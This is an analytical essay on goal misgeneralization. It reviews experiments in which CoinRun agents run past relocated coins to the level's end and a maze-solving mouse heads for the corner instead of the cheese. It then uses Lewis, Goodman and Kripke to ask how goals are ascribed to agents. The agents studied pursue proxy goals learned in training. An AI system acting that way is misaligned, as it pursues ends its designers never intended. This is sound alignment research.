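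Langosco and colleagues trained their agent for 200 million time steps and then put the coin in random places the agent could reach. It generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level, and agents from other random seeds did the same. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a forum post about the experiment by jbkjr and Langosco (2021), adds that the agent did collect coins it happened to run or jump into. The post also reports that the network from *Understanding RL Vision*, which a different team had trained, ran past moved coins too.

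Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the CoinRun training and found the clearest single case. In one of their test levels, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall while the coin lay behind it, visible in the picture. An agent seeking the coin would only have had to turn round. The researchers had also trained a second agent to seek coins, and in the same level it went back and got the coin.

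This failure is easy to prevent. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. Doing this in 2% of levels was enough to make the agents miss the coin far less often. One commenter on the forum post read its graph as showing a drop to about a third. Shah and colleagues instead let the coin appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, and the resulting agents reached coins anywhere in the level, including areas where no coin had appeared during training.

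The success of these differently trained agents shows that networks of this general kind can pick out a small coin and steer towards it, so an inability to do so does not explain the original agent's failure. The result with the rightmost 20% also counts against the contrived goal "the coin if it lies in the last fifth of the level, otherwise the end". That goal fitted those agents' training perfectly, but they did not behave that way in the test.

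Shah and colleagues also trained agents on the usual levels, with the coin always at the end, but they used a different training algorithm and gave their networks a memory. Like the original agent, these agents ran past coins that had been moved, so the failure does not depend on the original algorithm or the lack of memory.

### Hitting the coin by accident

An agent that ignores the coin still often hits it, because the coin may lie where the agent runs or lands on its way from left to right. Armstrong and colleagues tested their standard agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. Without a comparison, someone could mistake it for a clumsy agent that was trying to get coins.

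Their comparison was a simple program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down. It took no notice of the coin or of anything else, and it got the coin in 55.50% of levels. The trained agent did better by 3.63 percentage points. Chance in the choice of test levels would move the agent's score by only about 0.2 points, since

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5913 \times 0.4087}{50{,}000}} \approx 0.0022,$$

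so the excess needs an explanation.

Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the agent had simply learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. An agent that survives longer runs into more coins. A weak attraction to coins would also make the agent collect more of them than the simple program did. The comparison cannot distinguish these explanations, because the simple program both ignored the coin and played badly.

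Shah and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running the same trained agents with the coin invisible, which kept the agents' skill and removed only the sight of the coin. The agents earned almost the same reward. If seeing the coin had drawn them towards it, hiding it should have lowered their score. With ten agents and 1,000 runs each, chance would move the difference between the two scores by roughly 0.7 percentage points. An attraction worth the full 3.63 points would probably have been detected, but one worth half a point could have been missed.

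The agents may still have been slightly drawn to coins. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it behaved as though the coin were invisible. Their agents missed it less often than that, even when every training coin had been at the end of the level. They don't explain the gap, and their figures differ considerably from those of Armstrong and colleagues, who learned from one of the original researchers that the two teams had used different baselines. Even if the agents did drift slightly towards coins, "the end of the level" would be a less exact description of their goal but still a far better one than "the coin".

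To make the coin-seeking agent, Armstrong and colleagues used an algorithm that compared images from training with unrewarded images from the test levels. It produced two hypotheses about what the reward was for, one corresponding to getting the coin and the other to getting to the right. A person could then choose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training on the coin hypothesis, the agent got 71.70% of coins, which gives an idea of the highest score to expect. Another version, which pursued the average of the two hypotheses, got 65.42%. The standard agent's 59.13% is only about a fifth of the way from the coin-blind program's score to the coin-seeking agent's. Success rates are a crude measure here, because an agent that ignores the coin altogether scores only about 16 percentage points lower than one that seeks it.

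Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a test for whether an agent intended an outcome. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good, had it been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. Someone who burns down his garage for the insurance money would not bother if he were going to get the money anyway. In CoinRun, the test would guarantee the agent the coin even if it stood still. An agent that had been running right only for the coin would then have no reason to run, so running anyway would be evidence that it had not intended to get the coin. The test assumes that an agent will adapt whenever it would gain by doing so. An agent too inflexible to change its behavior when an outcome is guaranteed would fail the test for any outcome, including ones it was pursuing.

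There is some evidence that moving the coin has little effect on an ordinary agent's choices. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a CoinRun agent and had it ask an expert for help whenever it gave no action a clearly higher probability than the others. It asked mostly at the far right wall and rarely when it met a coin in the middle of a level, although the coin's position was what had changed since training. They suggest that at the wall the agent realizes there is no coin. A simpler explanation is that in training the agent had never been at the wall with the level still running.

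Trinh and colleagues then trained two controllers to decide when the expert should take over. The first received the raw image, and called the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. The second received only the output of the next-to-last layer of the agent's network. It called the expert 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% without one, and seemed to respond to ledges instead. The researchers conclude that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. That may be too strong, since the second controller had access to only one layer, and an earlier layer could represent coins without passing the information on.

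### Through the end wall

The agent's behavior when the coin was moved is evidence that the coin was not its goal, unless it wanted the coin and was wrong about where it was. "The end of the level" is also a rather vague description of the goal. The agent might have been heading for the wall there or for the place furthest to the right, or it might have kept going right with no destination. In ordinary levels the wall stops the character, so all three possibilities lead to the same moves.

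Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept moving right. If it had a fixed probability $p$ of stopping or turning back, the chance of no exceptions in 114 cases would be $(1-p)^{114}$, which falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 2.6%, so exceptions, if there are any, are rare. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the policy's goal was to move right, because an agent whose goal was the wall should have stayed there or gone back to it.

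The test rules out the goal of being at the wall, but not the goal of having touched it. In training, the level ended as soon as the agent reached the wall, because it touched the coin there. An agent whose goal was to touch the wall once would achieve it on the way through and then have no reason to return.

The researchers also examined the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward. They compared its estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. In a typical run through the passable wall, the estimate was highest at about the 35th step, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training, but the agent kept going.

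Other evidence suggests that a critic in this game can respond to coins, at least where they appeared in training. *Understanding RL Vision* reports that the critic's estimate jumped from 95% to 98% when the network mistook a yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. The shape was next to a wall. When jbkjr and Langosco analysed the same network in levels with moved coins, the coins generally no longer raised the estimate. Perhaps the critic had learned to recognize a coin beside a wall, since every coin in training was beside one.

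Jacob Hilton, who had worked on the original analysis, commented on the post that the network had trained on an older version of CoinRun, which displayed the character's speed in a corner of the image. The moved-coin levels came from a newer version without that display. They were therefore less familiar to the network than jbkjr and Langosco had intended, and some of the change in the critic may be unrelated to the coin. Hilton had no doubt that getting to the end of the level was the best description of what the agent was trying to do.

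### Four candidate goals

The table compares four goals with the evidence. It combines results from agents trained by different teams, so the comparison is sound only if those agents were alike in the relevant ways. The last two rows describe hypothetical levels and give the behaviour to expect from a capable agent with each goal.

| Test | Touch the coin | Touch the end wall | Reach the rightmost point | Keep moving right |
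|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: coin at the right-hand end | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Coin moved: agent runs past it to the end | Ruled out | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Moved coin made invisible: reward almost unchanged | Ruled out | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| End wall passable: agent runs through it every time | No new evidence | Ruled out if the goal is to stay there, open if one touch is enough | Fits | Fits |
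| Critic's estimates: high at the end with or without a coin, highest just before the wall | Poor fit | Fits | Poor fit | Poor fit |
| *Hypothetical:* agent starts to the right of a passable end wall, with open ground ahead | Goes to the coin | Turns back to the wall | Goes right | Goes right |
| *Hypothetical:* dead end on the right, with a way round that first leads left | Goes to the coin | Takes the way round | Takes the way round | Stays in the dead end |

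The row about the critic is evidence only about the critic. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, although the agent then went further right, so the goal of reaching the rightmost point fits the estimates badly. The estimates also rose towards the end of the level. They should have fallen if the critic had been predicting a reward for every step to the right, because fewer such steps remained.

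The first hypothetical level would test the surviving version of the wall goal. An agent that starts beyond the wall has not touched it yet, so if touching it were the goal, the agent should turn back. A weakness of this test is that the agent might not recognize the wall from a side it never saw in training.

The agent's behavior in every test so far fits "reach the rightmost point" and "keep moving right" equally well. The two goals predict different behavior where getting further right requires going left for a while, as in the second hypothetical level. An agent trying to reach the rightmost point would back out of the dead end, while an agent trying only to keep moving right would go on pushing against the wall.

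If the agent stayed put, the result would be hard to interpret, because CoinRun gives agents little practice at turning back. Cobbe and colleagues designed a harder variant, CoinRun-Platforms, in which coins are scattered and the agent sometimes has to retrace its steps. They gave agents in that game a memory because exploring well requires one. An ordinary CoinRun agent might have the goal of reaching the rightmost point but be unable to work out the detour. A researcher could check by briefly retraining a copy of the agent with a reward for getting out of dead ends. If the copy learned this quickly, inability would be a poor explanation of the original agent's behaviour.

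Until someone runs this test, the choice between the two goals is underdetermined by the evidence, though the agent is presumably already disposed to turn back or to stay. There would begin to be a case for indeterminacy only if the agent turned back in some dead ends and not in others, for reasons unconnected with either goal. Even then, its inner workings or its training might give grounds for ascribing one goal rather than the other.

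"Keep moving right" may also seem too simple to count as a goal, since a program that holds down one key satisfies it. The trained agent also dodges enemies and times its jumps, but it could do this by following a rule that links each kind of obstacle to a response and contains no destination. None of the tests in the table excludes such a rule.

### How others describe the result

Published summaries of the experiment ascribe different goals to the agent, usually without noting the alternatives. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the agent ignored the moved coin and "navigated to its original location instead". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says the agent learned to go to the end of the level. *Institutional AI* (2026) says both that agents learned "directional preferences" and that they headed for the ends of levels.

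All of these are reasonable descriptions of what happened when the coin moved, but they differ when the agent can pass through the end wall. In every case, the agent ran through the coin's original location, just to the left of the wall, and continued beyond the wall. The description in *International AI Safety Report 2026* therefore fits the critic, whose estimate was highest at that location, better than it fits the agent's behaviour. The game generates each level with its own layout and length, so the agent had no single position to memorize, though the report's description could suggest that it had memorized one. The agent must have been responding to something it could see or to a direction.

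"The end of the level" still fits the tests if it means the furthest point the agent can reach, but not if it means staying at the wall. A directional goal fits every test of the agent so far. Langosco and colleagues first describe the rival goal as navigating to the right-hand end, then settle on "move right" because of the test with the passable wall. The difference matters for predicting what the agent will do in a new kind of level, but it matters little to a reader who only wants an example of a system pursuing the wrong thing.

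### When the actor and the critic disagree

The policy, or actor, goes right, while the critic's estimates are highest at the wall, so either could be the basis for ascribing a goal to the agent. The agent does not use the critic's estimates to choose actions, as jbkjr and Langosco point out, so deleting the critic's output after training would not change how the character moves. If we ascribe goals in order to explain and predict what the agent does, the actor's goal is the one that matters.

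The critic's role in training is one reason to ascribe its goal to the agent, since its estimates helped determine which actions became more likely. The actor could still end up with a different goal because no training level let the character get past the end wall. During training, going to the wall and going right called for the same actions, just as going to the coin and going to the end of the level did. The critic's estimates therefore never corrected the difference.

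A further reason not to treat the critic's estimate as a desire is that it is a prediction of reward. *Understanding RL Vision* explains that, because the only reward in the game comes from the coin, the estimate amounts to the probability that the agent will complete the level, with some discount for delay. A high estimate at a wall with no coin is then a false prediction that reward is about to arrive, and predicting reward at a place does not require wanting to be there. On this reading, the actor and the critic do not have conflicting goals. The system goes right, and it also contains a mistaken prediction that does not influence where it goes.

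A researcher could let the critic's forecast control the agent's actions by attaching a new controller that always chose the action leading to the highest estimate. The agent would then presumably stop at the wall. It would pursue a different goal, even with the critic's network unchanged, because a different part of the system would be choosing its actions. The critic is therefore a risky guide for anyone inspecting a trained system. Langosco and colleagues note that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned to estimate reward correctly, so a critic that responded properly to every coin would not show that the agent would fetch one.

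## The maze: the cheese, the corner or both

CoinRun agents ran past moved coins so consistently that few people would still say the coin was their goal. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes, where the results were less clear. When they moved the reward, one agent reached it in most mazes but in many others went to the area where the reward used to be.

### From a single square to a wide region

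The agent is a mouse rewarded for reaching cheese. In the first experiment, the cheese was in the top right corner of every training maze, so reaching the cheese always meant reaching the corner. When the researchers later put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

Langosco and colleagues then weakened the link between the cheese and the corner by training further agents with the cheese at a random spot within a square region in the top right. They varied the width of that region from 1 to 16. Agents trained on larger regions did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but performance improved more slowly with region size than the researchers had expected. Agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

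Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with regions up to size 10 and tried to correct the mouse partway through training. They showed runs to GPT-4, a language model, which in 80% of queries pointed out that the training mazes did not separate the cheese from its location. They then had it compare pairs of runs in mazes with the cheese anywhere, built a new reward from its preferences, and continued training in the original mazes. This helped at most region sizes, with the largest gain at size 4. It made no difference at size 1, where every run to the corner also reaches the cheese, so the new reward's penalty for ignoring the cheese never applied.

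### A different network

Most of what researchers know about the mouse's behaviour comes from a different network than the one in the first experiment. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied the network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese anywhere in the top right 5-by-5 region, so the cheese and the corner were already partly separated in training.

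*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy*, a forum post about the same network, reports that maze squares with two even coordinates are always open and those with two odd coordinates are always walls. A 5-by-5 corner region therefore has 9 squares that are always open and 4 that are always walls. The other 12 vary, but because the mazes have no loops or sealed-off areas, between 4 and 8 of them are open in any maze larger than the region. This left 13 to 17 possible squares for the cheese. If each was equally likely, the cheese was in the corner itself in only roughly 6% to 8% of those training mazes.

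In some of the other mazes, the cheese lay on the way to the corner, so a mouse heading for the corner would have run into it. In the rest, a mouse that went to the corner and stayed there would have missed the cheese. The trained network reached the cheese in nearly every training run, so its training behaviour fits the goals "the cheese" and "the cheese if it is near the corner, otherwise the corner", but not "the corner".

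Training also gave the mouse little practice at choosing between a distant corner and cheese somewhere else, which it later had to do. Peli Grietzer, who carried out the statistical analysis, notes in a post about it that in almost all possible training mazes, the paths to the cheese and the corner split inside the 5-by-5 region.

### What the mouse did at the fork

Because the mazes have no loops, only one direct path connects any two squares. The paths from the start to the cheese and to the corner usually run together for a while and then part at a fork. Mini and colleagues ran the mouse once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They discarded the mazes without a fork, where the mouse had no choice to make, and those with the cheese in the region where it appeared during training. In the remaining 5,239 mazes, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

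Not all of the other 28.6% of runs ended at the corner. Mini and colleagues mention mazes in which the mouse reached neither the cheese nor the corner, and show one in which it headed for the upper right but settled lower down. According to *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy*, the mouse gets stuck in unexpected places only very rarely. The main statistics record only whether it reached the cheese, so they don't show how many of the misses ended at the corner.

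Mini and colleagues then tried to predict the outcome from the layout of the maze. They used logistic regression, which fits the log-odds of reaching the cheese as a weighted sum of measurements:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{cheese})}{1-P(\text{cheese})} = b_0 + b_1 d_1 + b_2 d_2 + b_3 d_3.$$

$d_1$ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right square, $d_2$ is the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and $d_3$ is the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. All three weights were negative, so greater distances made the mouse less likely to reach the cheese. The table shows how accurately different combinations predicted the outcome in mazes not used for fitting.

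| Measurements used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always predict "reaches the cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three distances | 82.4% |
| Without cheese to corner, straight line | 75.9% |
| Without fork to cheese, steps | 81.9% |
| Without fork to cheese, straight line | 81.7% |

Predicting from the three distances produces about 38% fewer errors than always predicting cheese, so the mouse was not choosing at random. The prediction is still wrong in more than one maze in six. Some of these errors are unavoidable because each move is sampled from the network's action probabilities, so a second run in the same maze might have ended differently.

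A longer path could lower the success rate just by giving the mouse more chances to go wrong. To check, Grietzer and a colleague edited mazes by hand, adding steps between the fork and the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same. This reliably lowered the probability that the mouse's first move from the fork was towards the cheese, so path length affects the choice itself.

The effect of straight-line distance from the fork is more surprising, since a mouse can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues found that this distance helped predict the outcome after they controlled for the number of steps, and concluded that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it. The evidence for this is thin. The two distances are closely correlated (0.886), and in a second batch of 10,000 runs, Grietzer found that leaving out the straight-line distance did not reduce accuracy. Mini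 and colleagues also ran the regression on thirteen networks, trained with regions of size 3 to 15. The weight on straight-line distance from the fork was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one, while the other two weights were negative in all thirteen.

### A test without a winner

Moving the coin in CoinRun gave strong evidence against one of the two goals, while moving the cheese in the maze gave evidence against both as complete descriptions. A simple calculation of the relative odds of the two goals would not show this.

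Suppose that every miss was a run to the corner, and that a mouse with either goal reaches it in nine mazes out of ten. Each maze in which the mouse reached the cheese then multiplies the odds of "cheese" against "corner" by 9, and each miss divides them by 9. With about 3,741 successes and 1,498 misses, the odds come to $9^{2243}$ to 1 in favour of "cheese". But if the goal were the cheese, we would expect only about 524 misses. The hypothesis that the mouse goes for the cheese in 71.4% of mazes and for the corner in the rest fits the results better than "cheese" does by a factor of more than $10^{300}$. An interpreter who considered only the two original goals would therefore become almost certain that the goal was the cheese, even though that hypothesis describes the mouse's behaviour poorly.

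One could still say that the mouse always wants the cheese but often fails to get it. A commenter on Grietzer's post similarly suggested that the network was too weak to support general conclusions and that a more capable agent would find the cheese more than 90% of the time. One of the researchers replied that these networks reach the cheese nearly every time in training, and that even the one trained with a 15-by-15 region sometimes goes to the corner. Clumsiness also gives no reason to expect the distance between the cheese and the corner to be the best predictor of failure. Mini and colleagues found parts of the network that track the cheese even in unfamiliar places, which is evidence against the idea that the mouse overlooks it there.

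The description "the cheese if it is near the corner, otherwise the corner" fits the training runs but also does badly in the test. It predicts that the mouse will ignore the cheese in all 5,239 mazes, unless "near" covers much more than the training region. A description that fits has to give both the cheese and the corner some role.

### One goal that weighs both

Perhaps the mouse has a single goal in which both places count for something, as a person choosing a flat might care about both rent and distance from work. In the simplest version, the cheese has a fixed value $v_c$, the corner has a fixed value $v_k$, and each step of delay multiplies a value by a factor $\gamma$ just below 1. If the cheese is $n_c$ steps from the fork and the corner is $n_k$ steps away, the mouse should go for the cheese when

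$$v_c\,\gamma^{n_c} > v_k\,\gamma^{n_k}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad n_c - n_k < \frac{\ln(v_c/v_k)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}.$$

Training used a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.999$. If the mouse discounted at the same rate and valued the cheese 5% more than the corner, it would accept up to 48 extra steps to get the cheese.

This predicts that a longer path to the cheese makes the mouse less likely to choose it, and Grietzer's edited mazes support this. It also predicts that a longer path to the *corner* makes the mouse more likely to choose the cheese, but here the evidence is mixed. On its own, the number of steps from the fork to the corner predicted the outcome slightly worse than always guessing "cheese". However, when Grietzer added the number of steps from the cheese to the corner as a variable in a regression with the three original distances, accuracy rose to 84.1% and the new weight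 was positive. In a maze without loops, the path from the cheese to the corner goes through the fork, so its length is $n_c + n_k$. With $n_c$ held fixed, a positive weight therefore means that a more distant corner makes the cheese more likely, as weighing predicts.

Grietzer declined to interpret this result because the measurement has a negative weight when used alone, and a change of sign often comes from a statistical artefact among correlated variables. That caution is reasonable, but we would also expect the change from weighing, because the length of the whole path, when used alone, is partly a proxy for $n_c$, which counts against the cheese.

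The straight-line distances are a bigger problem for the simple version. Only steps cause delay, so neither straight-line distance should matter once the step counts are fixed. The effect of distance from the fork may not be real, but the distance from the cheese to the corner was the strongest predictor.

Grietzer suggests a way to accommodate it. The mouse might get some value at every step from being close to the corner and a constant value from being on the same square as the cheese, without knowing that reaching the cheese ends the run. Cheese near the corner would then be worth more, because the mouse could get both values at once. Grietzer doubts that this model would fit the data in detail but thinks it deserves a fair test. The model also requires the mouse to have a false belief that is harder to excuse than a CoinRun agent's belief that coins are always at the right-hand end, since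 every training run in which the mouse reached the cheese ended when it did so.

The mouse can't value the corner only as a place to touch once. If it did, and also wanted the cheese, it would have gone back for the cheese after touching the corner, provided it had time, and Mini and colleagues would have counted the run as a success.

Other maze agents do seem to rank their options on a single scale. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours, then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects. They gave every object a score and assumed that an agent chooses A over B with probability $\sigma(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Under this assumption, an agent that chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time should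 choose A over C about 88% of the time. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequently chosen object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

An agent with a separate rule for each pair of objects could have preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, but such cycles must have been uncommon. Brown and Young's result therefore supports a stable ranking of objects. But they averaged each preference over 100 mazes, which evens out differences in distance, so an agent's priorities may still shift with its position in a maze.

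### Two goals and a switch

Mini and colleagues prefer to say that the network has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. On this account, the mouse seeks the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others. The switch between goals could depend on anything in the image, including straight-line distances that don't affect how far the mouse has to travel.

Grietzer attributes the effect of these distances to training. The mouse was rewarded for reaching cheese that was usually close to it and always close to the corner, so its pursuit of cheese is activated more strongly the more a new maze resembles those situations. This explanation applies shard theory, which treats an agent as a collection of learned influences, or "shards", whose strength depends on the context.

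If the switch were sharp, the mouse should nearly always go for the cheese within a certain distance and nearly always ignore it beyond that. Grietzer reports that in the ordinary mazes the distances have smooth effects, without jumps or thresholds. A switch that works by probabilities could produce these effects, but it would be harder to tell apart from weighing. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior*, a later study of the same network, found a sharper change in 15-by-15 mazes with no inner walls. There, the cheese changed the mouse's preferred direction abruptly when it was nearby and hardly at all when it was far away. Its effect on the network's internal activity had largely faded by about four squares along the diagonal.

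### No goal, only reflexes

The mouse might also have only a collection of reflexes, such as "step towards a yellow patch if one is close" and "follow the edge up or right", and no goal of either kind. These reflexes would have taken it to the cheese in training but would take it to various places outside training.

Reflexes should stop working when their cues are missing. In the wall-less mazes without cheese, *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* found that the mouse tended towards the upper right only near the edges and corners. In the middle, its preferred directions looked arbitrary. A mouse with the corner as its goal should have headed there from everywhere, so this counts against a corner goal, and therefore against both weighing and switching in their simple forms. The runs that ended at neither the cheese nor the corner count against them too. But the training mazes were full of walls,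 and a mouse that had learned to reach the corner along corridors might be unable to find it without them, which would be a loss of capability and show little about its goal.

Reflexes alone don't easily explain the mouse's success in ordinary mazes. To reach cheese outside the training region, the mouse often has to move away from it first, and a rule such as "step towards the yellow patch" would run it into walls. The reflexes would have to respond to the layout of the walls between the mouse and the cheese. The more they do this, the harder they are to distinguish from a goal, at least on a behavioural definition like that of Shah and colleagues.

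Weighing and reflexes may describe the same process at different scales. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* proposes that many components of the network each push the policy in a particular direction, and that it moves in the direction with the larger total push. Each component would resemble a reflex, while adding up the pushes would amount to weighing the cheese against the corner.

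### Whether weighing and switching differ

At a single fork, weighing and switching can always be made to agree. Let $s(x)$ be the probability that the switch selects the cheese in a maze with layout $x$. Now consider a mouse that weighs the two places, with some randomness in its choices, and values the cheese above the corner by

$$W(x) = \ln\frac{s(x)}{1-s(x)}.$$

If it chooses the cheese with probability $\sigma(W(x))$, it behaves exactly like the mouse with the switch. The sum on the right-hand side of the regression equation could therefore be either the difference in value between the cheese and the corner or the setting of a switch.

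This equivalence holds only because $W$ may depend on the layout in any way. Grietzer objects that such a utility function would be badly gerrymandered, since the value of the cheese would vary with a strange mixture of distances. If an interpreter allows such functions, the claim that the mouse weighs the cheese against the corner is consistent with any pattern of choices at the fork.

If a mouse weighs fixed values, it has less and less reason to turn back once it has left the fork for the corner. Each step brings the corner one step nearer and puts the cheese one step further away, which multiplies the value of going for the cheese, relative to that of going for the corner, by $\gamma^2$. A mouse that switches between goals need not become less likely to turn back. If its switch responds to visible closeness, it could turn back where the corridor to the corner runs alongside the cheese,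 with only a wall between them.

A researcher could build such a maze and read the probability of turning back directly from the network at each square, so that one chance move wouldn't affect the result. If the probability rose beside the cheese, it would be wrong to describe the mouse as having fixed values. Grietzer weakly suspects that the mouse's priorities shift in this way as it moves, but points out that statistics from the fork can't show this because they cover only one position in each maze.

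If the probability did not rise, and no other maze distinguished the two accounts, weighing and switching would predict all the same behavior. Both would describe the mouse as drawn to the cheese and the corner, and they would differ only in whether they counted that as one goal or two. Davidson's comparison with Fahrenheit and centigrade would fit this difference well.

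## Whether one of the tied goals was more natural

Grietzer objected that a mouse whose values vary with a strange mixture of distances would have a gerrymandered goal, however well that goal fitted its choices. This objection relies on eligibility, which is how well suited a content is to be what an agent wants or believes. If "the coin" were a more eligible goal than "the right-hand end", or the reverse, an interpreter could break the tie left by training without testing the agent with the coin moved.

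### Grue and quus

The philosopher Nelson Goodman coined the word "grue" in the mid-twentieth century. A thing is grue if someone examined it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody did and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These emeralds support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two statements differ about emeralds not examined before that date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) concludes that learning from experience requires distinguishing predicates we may project onto new cases from those we may not.

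"Grue" seems contrived because its definition mentions a date. But "green" would seem contrived for the same reason to people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", which applies to things that are blue if examined before the date and otherwise green. They would define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, otherwise bleen".

Saul Kripke, drawing on Wittgenstein, raised a similar puzzle about what people intend. Someone has done many sums, none with a number above some bound $b$. Consider a rival to addition:

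$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if neither number exceeds } b,\\ 5 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

All the person's past answers fit both "plus" and "quus", so those answers alone don't make it true that they meant to add. Their dispositions may not make it true either, because a person given enormous numbers might find the problem too hard and compute neither function.

The gerrymandered goal "the coin in levels seen so far, otherwise the wall" has the same structure as its counterpart in the corridor. It matches "the coin" in every level so far and never requires different behaviour from "the wall".

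### Lewis's answer

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, argued that fit with behaviour could never exclude all the perverse interpretations. Take two possible worlds in which the agent sees and does exactly the same things. In world A the rest of the level is ordinary, while in world B everything outside the agent's view is lava. Suppose a sensible interpretation gives A a probability of 0.3 and a value of 10, and gives B a probability of 0.1 and a value of 2 (the figures are illustrative). Together the two worlds have a probability of 0.4 and an average value of

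$$\frac{0.3 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 2}{0.4} = 8.$$

Swapping the two worlds gives the lava world a probability of 0.3 and a value of 10, but the total probability is still 0.4 and the average value is still 8. Only that total and that average affect which action is best, because the agent's evidence and behaviour are the same in both worlds. So an interpretation on which the agent expects unseen lava and hopes for it fits as well as the sensible one.

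Lewis concluded that fit must be supplemented, in part by a presumption in favour of eligible contents. Eligibility depends on how natural the relevant properties are. However arbitrarily things are sorted, the things in each group share some property. Only a few properties, such as having a certain electric charge, make the things that share them genuinely alike. Other properties are natural to a greater or lesser degree. People can think about grue, but an interpretation that ascribes a thought about green is better, other things being equal.

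This gives Lewis a short answer to Kripke. Adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get large, and quadding is "worse by a disjunction". Addition is therefore the default interpretation, and no further fact about the person is needed to favour it. People can still intend to quadd if they make a special effort. Someone might resolve to start quadding tomorrow to tease philosophers, and "addition" would then fit their thoughts badly.

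The same reasoning favors "the wall" over "the coin in levels seen so far, otherwise the wall". An agent that always runs to the wall fits both goals equally well, but the second is worse because it adds a disjunction. The second might still be the better description if the agent were unusual in some way, for instance if its network checked whether a level was familiar and chose its target accordingly.

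In the corridor calculation, an interpreter could dismiss gerrymandered goals only by giving them a low prior. Lewis makes the stronger claim that being eligible is part of what makes a content the one an agent wants. He denies that the presumption is a bet, with or without evidence, about what agents usually want.

### What eligibility is supposed to do

Readers often take Lewis to say that a word or thought refers to the most natural thing that roughly fits its use. In *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, Weatherson accepts this only as a rule of thumb. He argues that naturalness matters because it affects which beliefs are reasonable, and therefore which beliefs a charitable interpreter should ascribe.

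Elliott corrects several misreadings of Lewis. Fit comes first, and eligibility mainly breaks ties between interpretations that fit equally well. Naturalness is only one of several presumptions about content, and Elliott doesn't regard it as especially essential to Lewis's view. Another presumption is that some basic desires, such as a craving for a saucer of mud for its own sake, would be unintelligible. The interpreter also isn't supposed to make the agent as rational as possible, because ordinary agents make mistakes, and an interpretation that turned every mistake into a success would be a bad one. A CoinRun agent that falls on a buzzsaw, for example, may have done so by mistake.

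Fit with the agent's dispositions takes priority over naturalness. So if the CoinRun agent is disposed to run past a coin it can see, the naturalness of coins cannot make the coin its goal. Naturalness could settle whether the goal is "coin" or "end" only if the agent's dispositions favoured neither.

Anandi Hattiangadi argues that no set of constraints can do what Lewis wants. In her talk *The Impossibility of Radical Interpretation* (Hattiangadi, 2014), whose theme she returned to in *Radical Interpretation and The Aggregation Problem* (2020), she first considers each constraint alone. Karl, Lewis's imaginary subject, is not perfectly rational, so some false interpretation makes him more rational than the true one does. Charity alone would therefore select the wrong interpretation, and she holds that the same is true of every other constraint proposed so far. The interpreter must combine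 the constraints, and she appeals to Arrow's theorem about voting. It shows that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet a few seemingly reasonable conditions, one of which is that no single voter always prevails.

A made-up case with three goals for a CoinRun agent shows how the trouble arises:

| Constraint | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | Moving right | End | Coin |
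| Charity | End | Coin | Moving right |
| Naturalness | Coin | Moving right | End |

Two of the three constraints rank moving right higher than reaching the end, two rank reaching the end higher than reaching the coin, and two rank reaching the coin higher than moving right, so a majority vote is cyclic and doesn't select a goal.

Elliott replies that this misdescribes Lewis's theory. In Hattiangadi's model, charity covers Karl's evidence and a separate principle covers his behaviour, so neither covers how he would have behaved given different evidence. But someone who never meets a clown can still fear clowns all their life, because of what they would do if they met one. Elliott puts evidence and behaviour together under fit, which takes precedence over the constraints on content. In the made-up case, moving right would win. Fit would then be what Arrow calls a dictator, which is objectionable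 in an election but not obviously so here.

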